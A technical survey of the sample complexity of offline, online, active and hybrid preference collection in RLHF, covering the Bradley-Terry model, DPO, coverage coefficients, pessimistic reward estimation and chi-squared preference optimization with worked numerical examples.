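# Sample complexity of online and active preference collection in RLHF theory

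## The learning problem and the ways of collecting preference data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers apply it to models that have already learned to predict text and imitate written demonstrations. It is popular partly because people who would struggle to write an ideal answer can often pick the better of two. But comparisons are expensive, and Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, describe the amount of human feedback that existing methods need as a major barrier to getting new capabilities out of RLHF. Some learning theorists therefore study how many comparisons a training procedure needs and how much that number can be reduced by collecting them better.

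### Prompts, responses and labels

Each preference data point consists of a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a binary label for the response that the labeller preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label does not record why or by how much.

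Theorists treat the language model as a policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns to each prompt $x$ a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ over responses. Prompts are drawn independently from some distribution, and the model responds once to each. This is a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the context, the whole response is the action, and no action affects the next prompt. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes it as a Markov decision process (the standard model of sequential decisions) with a horizon of one step. Xie and colleagues instead count each token as an action, but their labels still compare complete responses.

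To connect labels with quality, nearly all of this theory uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has an unobserved reward $r^*(x,y)$, and the probability of a preference depends only on the difference in rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response with a reward advantage of 2 wins 88% of comparisons, an advantage of 1 wins 73%, and an advantage of 0.1 wins 52.5%. So the reward has a definite unit, and an error of 0.1 is a difference a single labeller would barely notice. Adding the same constant to every response's reward for a given prompt changes no preference probability, so labels carry information only about reward differences.

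The usual estimate of the reward is the one that makes the observed labels most probable. Writing $y_i^+$ for the preferred response and $y_i^-$ for the other in comparison $i$, the maximum likelihood estimate from $n$ comparisons is

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

If the reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle$ for a known feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ of dimension $d$, this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. In practice, $\phi$ comes from inside the language model. Liu and colleagues list its dimension as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3, so a factor of $d$ in a bound is large.

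### The KL-regularized objective and the DPO loss

Training does not simply maximize the estimated reward. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before preference training, anchors a penalty in the objective:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses from $\pi$, of the log ratio of their probability under $\pi$ to their probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two policies agree. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the responses on which the reward estimate is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto one high-reward answer. Training uses the estimate $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$.

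For any reward $r$ the maximizer has a closed form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big).$$

Take a prompt with just three possible responses, the best of which the reference policy almost never produces.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability, $\beta = 1$ | Optimal probability, $\beta = 0.25$ |
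|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| B | 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

At $\beta = 1$ the factor $e^2 \approx 7.4$ raises C's probability from 1% to about 4%, and a learner with no information about C would lose little. At $\beta = 0.25$ the factor is $e^8 \approx 3{,}000$, and C becomes the most likely response. The learner then needs an accurate estimate of C's reward, but C appears in only about one in fifty pairs from the reference policy. Much of the theory concerns this difficulty, which arises when $\beta$ is small and the reference policy rarely produces the best response.

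Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the closed form also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The sum $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute over all possible texts, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula. Substituting into the likelihood leaves a loss in the policy alone, that of direct preference optimization (DPO):

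$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right).$$

Each policy thus has an implicit reward, equal to $\beta$ times its log ratio to the reference policy. In the table at $\beta = 1$, the log ratios of C and A are about 1.45 and −0.55, and their difference is the true reward difference of 2. A gradient step on the loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning stage. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, it solves the same maximum likelihood problem as fitting a reward model, only in different variables, so it adds no information and is limited by the same shortage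 of labels.

### Five ways to collect the comparisons

In offline collection the labelling ends before training starts:

1. Draw $n$ prompts, and for each one draw two responses from the reference policy or some other existing model.
2. Ask a labeller to compare each pair.
3. Fit a reward model or run DPO on the $n$ comparisons, and return the resulting policy.

Everything then depends on how well those pairs represent the responses of good policies, which theorists measure with coverage coefficients.

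Online collection puts labelling inside the training loop. In round $t$ of $T$:

1. Fit the policy $\pi^{(t)}$ to all comparisons so far.
2. Draw a new prompt and two responses from $\pi^{(t)}$.
3. Obtain the label and add the comparison to the dataset.

Xie and colleagues call this version passive exploration, because nothing in the loop encourages unusual responses. Online DPO works this way with one pair per round, while iterative DPO labels a large batch from each policy and updates less often. The learner gets new information about a response only if the current policy produces it. In the example above, C loses a comparison with A 12% of the time. If it loses the first time it appears, the fitted reward of C drops, the next policy produces C even less often, and the mistake may take a very long time to correct.

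Deliberate exploration keeps the loop but changes the fitting or the sampling so that the learner tries responses whose rewards it does not yet know. A common principle is optimism, where the learner acts on the most favourable reward function that still fits the data. The chosen response is then either good or receives a label that reveals the error in that reward function. Xie and colleagues add a bonus term to the DPO loss for this purpose and compare each response from the current policy with one from the reference policy.

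Active querying also lets the learner choose which pairs to have labelled. The learner starts from a pool of prompts and candidate pairs, scores each pair by how much its label would reduce uncertainty, and requests labels only for the pairs that score well. With a linear reward, a pair is uncertain when its feature difference points in a direction that earlier comparisons hardly covered. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar score to choose a policy instead of individual pairs. Its main policy is the current best guess, and it chooses a second policy to disagree with the first as informatively as possible, within a limit on how far the two may differ. Every pair that the two policies generate is still labelled, so the method selects which policies generate the responses but does not filter individual queries.

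Hybrid collection starts with an offline dataset of $n_{\text{off}}$ comparisons and adds $T$ batches of $m$ new ones, for a total of $n_{\text{off}} + mT$ labels. Xiong and colleagues modelled it on industrial practice. LLaMA 2's developers started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons, kept them in the training mixture throughout, and collected new labels roughly every week. That schedule allows only about fifty rounds a year, so an algorithm that needs a refit after every label would be impractical for such a team.

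"Online" has two meanings in this literature, and confusing them makes results look contradictory. It can mean that the model in training supplies new responses, or that somebody supplies new labels. Standard RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, is online only in the first sense. Rafailov and colleagues describe a stage in which the policy generates responses and a fixed reward model scores them. The learner may generate millions of responses this way while the number of comparisons stays at $n$, and the scores contain no information about human preferences beyond what is in those $n$ labels and the form of the reward model. Judgements from a separate, stronger language model are new data, and the theory counts them exactly as it counts a person's. Xie and colleagues draw a related distinction between two explanations for poor results. One is a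 lack of responses from the current model, which experimenters had blamed for the weakness of offline DPO. The other is that a method has many such responses but none is the one it needed to try.

### Measures of performance

Let $\pi^*_\beta$ be the policy that maximizes $J_\beta$ and $\hat\pi$ the policy that the algorithm returns. The suboptimality gap is $J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi)$, and the goal in most theorems is to bring it below some $\varepsilon$. In the three-response example, the untrained reference policy has value 0.41. The optimal value is 0.55 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 0.25$, so the reference policy has a gap of 0.14 and 0.58, respectively.

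Theorems differ in what $\varepsilon$ measures. A lemma of Xiong and colleagues implies that the gap in $J_\beta$ equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\hat\pi$ from $\pi^*_\beta$, so dividing a bound on the gap by $\beta$ gives a bound on the KL divergence. The gap in unregularized reward is a different quantity. The optimal policy at $\beta = 0.25$ has a regularized gap of zero by definition, but its expected reward is 1.56, while a policy that always returned C would have an expected reward of 2. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) contrasts the rate for simple regret, which measures only the quality of the final decision, with the rate for recovering the full probabilistic policy. A learner may well rank C first while its probability for C is still far from 0.58.

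Regret adds up the gaps over all rounds, $\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi^{(t)})\big]$, so it penalizes the learner for poor policies used along the way. This penalty is debatable in RLHF, because if only paid labellers see the intermediate responses, a bad response does no more harm than a good one. Xiong and colleagues therefore bound the gap of their main policy but not that of the exploring policy.

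Sample complexity is the number of labelled comparisons sufficient, or necessary for any method, to reach error $\varepsilon$ with high probability. Query complexity counts the labels that the learner requests, separately from rounds played and responses generated. The number of labels equals the number of rounds when the learner requests one label per round. The two can differ under active querying, where an algorithm might run for 100,000 rounds and request 5,000 labels.

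Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, show how to turn a regret bound into a sample bound for reinforcement learning in general. Suppose the expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most $C\,T^{1-\alpha}$. If the algorithm returns one of its $T$ policies, chosen uniformly at random, the expected gap of that policy is the average regret, at most $C\,T^{-\alpha}$. By Markov's inequality, its actual gap exceeds $C\,T^{-\alpha}/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. For regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, $\alpha = 1/2$, and $T = C^2/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ rounds are enough for a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, so halving the error quadruples the number of labels. With logarithmic regret, about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds would be enough, up to logarithmic factors. Xie and colleagues instead return the best of the policies,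 which is at least as good as the average, but their count of rounds leaves out the validation data needed to find it. A sample bound does not imply a regret bound, because an algorithm can find a good final policy after playing many bad ones.

An upper bound on sample complexity is a number of labels that suffices for a particular algorithm to reach error at most $\varepsilon$ on every problem that satisfies the assumptions. A minimax lower bound is a number of labels below which every algorithm has error greater than $\varepsilon$ on at least one problem in the class. When the two bounds match up to constants and logarithms, the number of labels needed in the worst case is known up to those factors. Comparing two upper bounds is less informative, since the larger may only reflect a loose proof. Showing that online collection beats offline collection on some class of problems requires an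 upper bound for the online method and a larger lower bound that holds for every offline method.

Instance-dependent bounds use features of the particular problem instead of assuming the worst case. Chen and colleagues give both kinds of bound for a classical optimistic algorithm in the ordinary bandit problem, where the learner picks one of $A$ options in each of $T$ rounds and sees a noisy reward. The worst-case regret is at most $8\sqrt{A\,T\log(T^2/\delta)}$. The instance-dependent bound is $10\log(T^2/\delta)\sum_a 1/\Delta(a)$, where $\Delta(a)$ is how much worse option $a$ is than the best and the sum runs over the inferior options. With ten options, nine of them 0.5 worse than the best, a million rounds and $\delta = 0.1$, the worst-case bound is about 138,000 and the instance-dependent bound about 5,400. As the gaps $\Delta(a)$ shrink toward zero, the instance-dependent bound grows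 without limit, and the worst-case bound becomes the smaller of the two.

### Assumptions that recur

Realizability requires that the learner's class of candidates contain the true reward or the optimal policy. For a reward model, this means that some $r$ in the class equals $r^*$, up to a shift for each prompt; for DPO-style methods, it means that the policy class contains $\pi^*_\beta$. Xie and colleagues point out that these requirements are essentially the same because the optimal policy has a closed form. The bound then depends on the size of the class, measured by $\log|\Pi|$ for a finite set of policies $\Pi$ or by the dimension $d$ for linear rewards. A bound of order $d/\varepsilon^2$ with $d = 4{,}096$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ comes to about 410,000 labels before constants, which suggests using such bounds to see how label requirements scale, not to estimate how many labels to collect.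 If realizability fails, some error can remain no matter how many labels the learner collects.

Theorists also assume that rewards are bounded. Xiong and colleagues take them to lie in $[0,1]$, and Xie and colleagues in $[0, R_{\max}]$. Without a bound, the maximum likelihood estimate can diverge on very small samples. If C has appeared once and won, the likelihood keeps rising as its estimated advantage goes to infinity. The bound also limits how lopsided a comparison can be. Lopsided comparisons provide little information, and this effect enters the theorems through the curvature constant $\kappa$.

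The remaining assumption is that all labels are drawn independently, given the prompts and responses, from one Bradley-Terry model with one reward function. Liu and colleagues stress that real feedback is subjective and varies between annotators. Suppose half the labellers always prefer the shorter answer and half always prefer the longer one. The pooled labels split evenly, which the fitted model can represent only by giving both answers the same reward, even though no labeller is indifferent. More labels would only make that estimate more precise. Some patterns of preference, such as cycles, do not fit any reward function.

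## What a fixed dataset must cover

An offline learner has to evaluate new policies using comparisons between an older policy's responses. The fitted reward is accurate for responses that appear often in the data but may be badly wrong for the rest. A coverage coefficient bounds how much larger the error can be on a new policy than on the data.

### Three coverage coefficients

All-policy coverage is the most demanding of the three. It takes the largest probability ratio over every policy in the class:

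$$C_{\text{all}} = \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\max_{x,y}\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A value of 50 means that no candidate policy produces any response more than 50 times as often as the reference policy does. Single-policy coverage uses the ratio for one policy only, normally the best one, and ignores how badly the data represent the others. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the maximum with an average,

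$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is never larger. For a policy that gives one fixed response to each prompt, $C^\pi$ is the average of $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at those responses, and *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) defines coverage in that form.

In the earlier example with three responses, C had a reference probability of 0.01, so a policy that always answers C has a coefficient of 100. One that always answers A has a coefficient of 1.7. For the KL-regularized optimum, the coefficient is 1.3 at $\beta = 1$ and 34 at $\beta = 0.25$, so the same data cover the optimum much less well when the penalty is weaker.

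When the reward is linear, exact responses matter less than directions in feature space. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison $i$, and let $\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, measure coverage by

$$\Lambda(\pi) = \left\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi(x))] - v\big)\right\|,$$

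where $v$ is a reference vector that the learner chooses. $\Lambda$ is large when the policy's average features differ from $v$ in a direction along which the compared responses rarely differed. Error bounds grow in proportion to $\Lambda$ but only to $\sqrt{C^\pi}$, so the quantity comparable to $C^\pi$ is $\Lambda^2$. This coefficient is often far smaller than a density ratio. A response that no labeller has ever seen can have good coverage if other comparisons isolate the same features.

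### Comparisons only cover differences

The definition includes the vector $v$ because labels depend only on reward differences. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Their difference is $(0,1)$, so no number of comparisons can provide information about the first coordinate. With $v = 0$, the coefficient of the first response is infinite, even though the data are enough to determine whether it beats the second, which is all we need to know. With $v$ equal to the second response's features, the coefficient is 1. Zhu and colleagues recommend setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

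A dataset can also contain every response many times and still not connect them all through comparisons. Suppose that labellers compare P only with Q, and S only with T. Adding 10 to the rewards of both S and T would not change the preference probability for either pair, so we cannot tell from the data whether the better of S and T beats the better of P and Q. Drawing both responses independently from one policy avoids this problem because every pair then has some chance of appearing, whereas a fixed pairing scheme may omit the pairs needed to connect the responses.

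Shared features can let a dataset determine the reward difference between two responses it never compares directly. In *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, Chen and Tan (2024) state the exact requirement for linear rewards: the feature difference between any two responses to the same prompt must be a linear combination of feature differences in the data. They show that if this condition fails, there are two reward functions that the data cannot distinguish, and every algorithm keeps a positive error on at least one of them however large $n$ becomes.

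### A best response with probability 0.001

Suppose a prompt's best response has probability 0.001 under the reference policy and, for now, that all other responses have a reward exactly 1 lower. About 2 in 1,000 sampled pairs contain the best response. The other 998 compare lower-reward responses with each other and provide no information about the best one.

With 1,000 labelled pairs, there is a 14% chance that the best response never appears. If it appears twice, it wins both comparisons with probability 0.53, wins only one with probability 0.39 and loses both with probability 0.07. The maximum likelihood estimate of its advantage is plus infinity after two wins, zero after a split and minus infinity after two losses. If the learner limits the range of estimates, the ends of that range replace the infinite values. None of the three estimates is close to the true value of 1.

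With $m$ direct comparisons, the standard error of the estimated advantage is about $2.3/\sqrt{m}$. Reducing it to 0.1 takes roughly 510 direct comparisons, and therefore about 255,000 labels. If the best response had probability 0.5, half of all pairs would compare it with a different response, and about 1,000 labels would be enough.

Missing one good response limits the loss, since the learner can fall back on an ordinary one. The larger problem is that the learner maximizes its estimated reward. If there are also 100 poor responses, each with probability 0.001 and a reward 1 below the ordinary ones, then among 1,000 pairs about ten of them will appear at least once and win every comparison they are in. The best response has a 45% chance of being unbeaten too, but even then nothing distinguishes it from the ten lucky ones. A learner that picks the highest estimated reward will therefore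 usually pick a poor response. Practitioners call this overoptimization or reward hacking, where the reward model's score keeps rising during training while true quality falls.

### Pessimism for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues separated the two halves of this problem, fitting the reward and choosing a policy with it. For the first half they bound the error of the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$. When $\Sigma$ is invertible, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

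$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_\Sigma = \Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \langle\hat\theta-\theta^*, z_i\rangle^2\Big)^{1/2} \le c\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

for a universal constant $c$. The left side is the root mean squared error of the predicted reward differences over the pairs in the data. If feature vectors have length at most $L$ and $\theta$ has length at most $B$, two rewards can differ by at most $2LB$, and the curvature constant is $\kappa = 2 + e^{2LB} + e^{-2LB}$. (The lemma has $LB$ in the exponent, but its proof gives $2LB$.)

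The proof compares the curvature of the negative log likelihood with its slope at $\theta^*$. The second derivative in any direction is an average of logistic slopes times squared feature differences, so moving from $\theta^*$ to $\hat\theta$ adds at least $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma^2/\kappa$ to the loss beyond its linear part. Since $\hat\theta$ fits the data at least as well as $\theta^*$, the linear part must lower the loss by at least that much. The slope at $\theta^*$ comes only from label noise. It is an average of $n$ independent terms with mean zero, and its size is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives the bound.

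So the estimate converges. The greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward, can fail anyway, and Zhu and colleagues show it on four responses to a single prompt. (A third feature coordinate, which only serves a normalization, is left out here.)

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | $n-1$ with response 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | $n-1$ with response 1, one with response 3 |
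| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | one with response 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

Only one comparison in the data, between responses 2 and 3, gives information about the first coordinate. Response 2 wins it by chance 27% of the time, which makes the estimated weight on that coordinate positive. Response 1 then looks better than response 4, and the greedy policy loses a full unit of reward. The expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$, so a million labels help no more than a thousand. This is consistent with the estimation bound, because the misjudged coordinate affects only one comparison in $n$ and adds little to the average error.

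Pessimism changes how the learner uses the estimate. It collects in a set $\Theta_n$ all the parameters that lie within the estimation bound, and scores each policy by the worst of them:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\theta\in\Theta_n}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\langle\theta,\phi(x,\pi(x)) - v\rangle\big].$$

For linear rewards, this score is the estimated value minus a penalty proportional to $\Lambda(\pi)$. In the example of the four responses with $v=0$, the true parameter is in $\Theta_n$ with high probability, so response 1 scores at most its true value of −0.9. Response 3 scores exactly 0, and response 4 scores at least 0.1 minus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. The learner therefore returns response 3 or 4, and always 4 once $n$ is large. Response 4 never appeared in a comparison, but its coefficient is close to 1 because the many comparisons of responses 1 and 2 isolate its only feature.

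The general proof splits the error into three parts. Writing $\hat J$ for the pessimistic score and measuring true value $J$ relative to the same $v$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the best score. The last bracket is at most zero because pessimistic scores do not exceed true values. Only the uncertainty about $\pi^*$ remains, so single-policy coverage is enough. For a greedy learner, the last bracket can be large and positive. We don't know in advance which policy the learner will select, so we have to assume that the data cover all of them.

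The resulting sample complexity is of order $\kappa^2\Lambda(\pi^*)^2 d/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the gap in unregularized reward. Later theorems reach $1/\varepsilon$ for the KL-regularized value. Zhu and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least order $\Lambda^2 d/\varepsilon^2$ labels on some problem with coefficient $\Lambda$, so pessimism is optimal up to constants and the factor $\kappa^2$. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a similar lower bound, in terms of coverage and dimension, for all purely offline methods.

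### General reward models and long responses

Zhu and colleagues assume fixed features and a trained final layer. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed that restriction with an algorithm called FREEHAND, which works with any bounded class $\mathcal R$ of reward functions that contains the true one:

1. Fit the maximum likelihood reward.
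2. Keep every reward function in the class whose log likelihood is within a set margin of the maximum.
3. Return the policy whose advantage over a reference distribution $\mu$ is largest under the least favourable of the rewards kept.

Their coefficient is the worst ratio of the error on the target policy to the error on the data. Let $e_r(y,y')$ be the amount by which $r$ understates the true reward difference between $y$ and $y'$. Then

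$$C_r(\pi) = \sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}[e_r(y,y')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[e_r(y_1,y_2)^2]}},$$

or zero if this is negative. The number of labels is of order $C_r(\pi)^2\kappa^2\log N/\varepsilon^2$, where $N$ counts the distinguishable reward functions in the class and $\log N$ is about $d$ for linear rewards. For linear rewards the guarantee matches that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithms. If $\pi$ is $\mu$ itself, the numerator vanishes for every $r$. FREEHAND therefore returns, with high probability, a policy at least as good as the distribution that supplied the data, whatever the data fail to cover. But step 3 is computationally hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues propose a relaxed version for practical use.

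When responses are built up over $H$ steps, single-policy coverage can be misleading. In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, the learner sees a reward at each step, so the data only have to cover each step of the target policy. Preference labels, however, apply to whole responses. Suppose a response has two steps, each with options $g$ and $b$, and the data contain only $(g,b)$ and $(b,g)$, half of each. Every option appears at every step half the time, so the per-step coefficient is only 2. If $g$ is better than $b$ by 1 at both steps, the two observed responses have equal total reward, so the labels are random, with equal odds. The same is true if $g$ is worse by 1 at both steps. The learner therefore cannot tell whether $(g,g)$ or $(b,b)$ is best, even though the total reward is a plain sum over steps.

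Zhan and colleagues prove that per-step coverage is not enough in general, because some problems keep a constant error for any amount of data. The learner needs coverage of complete responses, and they construct cases in which a per-step coefficient of $C$ becomes $C^H$ over a response of $H$ steps. For example, if a response requires ten even choices between two continuations, and only one is right each time, the ratio is 2 at each step and 1,024 for the whole response. The best response is then produced with probability about 0.001.

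Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, so the probability of any exact text is extremely low, and a bound in terms of exact density ratios would be useless. A bound in terms of $C_r$ may still be useful, because $C_r$ can be much smaller when the reward class treats paraphrases alike. Comparisons of one wording then provide evidence about another.

### Why a KL penalty is too weak

Neither algorithm is easy to run on a language model, and *Pointwise or Pairwise* still lists difficulty of implementation as the drawback of pessimism. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the KL penalty already used in practice could serve as a substitute. Huang and colleagues showed that it is not an adequate substitute but that a penalty based on a different divergence is.

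Let $e$ be the error in the estimated reward difference between a response from $\pi$ and one from the reference policy, and let $s_n^2$ be its mean square when both come from the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C^\pi s_n^2}.$$

The error on a new policy therefore depends on $C^\pi$, which equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A penalty of $\beta C^\pi$ increases with each policy's uncertainty. Since $\sqrt{C^\pi s_n^2} \le \beta C^\pi + s_n^2/(4\beta)$, the overestimate remaining after the penalty is at most $s_n^2/(4\beta)$ for whichever policy training selects. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If a policy always gives a response with reference probability 0.001, its KL divergence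 is 6.9 and its $C^\pi$ is 1,000. If the reference probability is 0.000001, the KL divergence only doubles to 13.8, while $C^\pi$ rises to one million.

Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO), changes the DPO loss by replacing each log ratio with the ratio plus its log:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

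It also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to $\pm 2R_{\max}$. The new loss corresponds to a penalty that combines a chi-squared term and a KL term. The KL term is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can make some probabilities exactly zero, and the formula that converts a policy into an implicit reward fails there. With the KL penalty alone, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by as much as $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, while the mixed penalty limits this factor to at most order $1+R_{\max}/\beta$.

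The paper's example has four responses, two of which each have probability 0.001 when there are $n = 500$ comparisons. There is roughly a one in seven chance that neither rare response appears in the data. If neither appears, two candidate reward functions fit the data equally well, one favouring the first rare response and the other the second, and the learner may choose the wrong one. The table gives the resulting policies at $\beta = 0.05$.

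| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Estimated reward | DPO | $\chi$PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Rare, good | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare, bad | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Common, bad | 0.498 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DPO and $\chi$PO use the same wrong reward estimate here. DPO gives almost all its probability to a response that nobody has labelled, and its expected reward is 0.01, down from 0.25 under the reference policy. $\chi$PO's expected reward is 0.49. Neither method could have found the rare good response from these data, so the fair comparison is with the common, decent response, which has a reward of 0.5. DPO also lowers the probability of both responses that appear in the data, including the one labellers preferred. Huang and colleagues point out that experimenters have seen the same thing in real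 DPO runs.

DPO would do well in this case with a larger $\beta$, losing only about 0.04 at $\beta = 0.17$. Huang and colleagues therefore construct a more complex instance where no $\beta$ works, because any value large enough to prevent overoptimization also keeps the policy too close to the reference. Adding a supervised term to the DPO loss, which other researchers had proposed as a form of pessimism, also fails on this instance.

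For $\chi$PO they prove that, for any comparison policy $\pi^*$ and a suitable $\beta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*] \lesssim V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ limits the differences in implicit reward within the policy class. The best $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which nobody knows, and Huang and colleagues see no clear way to choose it from the data. A choice that ignores $C^{\pi^*}$ still gives a guarantee, but with $(C^{\pi^*})^2$ under the root. At $C^{\pi^*} = 1{,}000$ that is a thousand times as many labels for the same bound.

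### The shape of the loss

DPO belongs to a family of offline methods that fit log ratios to preference labels using different loss functions. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analyse the family as ordinary loss minimization. They first observe that a low loss need not mean a good policy. A policy can rank every compared pair correctly by a tiny margin and still produce poor responses much of the time.

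The theorem bounds the KL divergence of the learned policy from the policy that minimizes the loss pair by pair. The curvature constant of the loss relates excess loss to squared error in the log-ratio differences on the data, and a flatter loss allows a larger error for the same excess. A single-policy coverage constant then relates that error to the error on the benchmark policy's responses.

The logistic loss used in DPO has little curvature when preferences strongly favor one response. Its second derivative is 0.25 when the two implicit rewards are equal, 0.10 when they differ by 2 and 0.007 when they differ by 5. The squared loss used in IPO, a close relative of DPO, has the same curvature everywhere. On a standard summarization benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues found that squared loss did better than logistic loss, and that removing the reference policy's probabilities from the loss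 made the results slightly but consistently worse. Both results agree with their theory.

The losses are hard to compare directly, however, because the two methods converge to different policies. With labels from the Bradley-Terry model, logistic loss recovers the reward difference, while squared loss recovers twice the preference probability minus one, which can never exceed 1. Better curvature therefore only means that IPO reaches its own target sooner. Results from one summarization task are not enough to determine which target is preferable.

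### Exponentially small error on a fixed problem

All the rates so far are worst-case rates, and offline learning can be much faster on a given problem. Chen and Tan study a finite set of prompts and responses with linear rewards, a unique best response to each prompt, and a fixed share of the comparisons for each pair. Their algorithm, RL-LOW, estimates the reward difference for each compared pair as the log odds of its observed win rate. To extend these estimates to responses that were never compared directly, it writes their feature difference as a weighted sum of feature differences in the data, with weights that minimize the estimate's variance. For each prompt, it then returns the response whose estimated reward is higher than all others.

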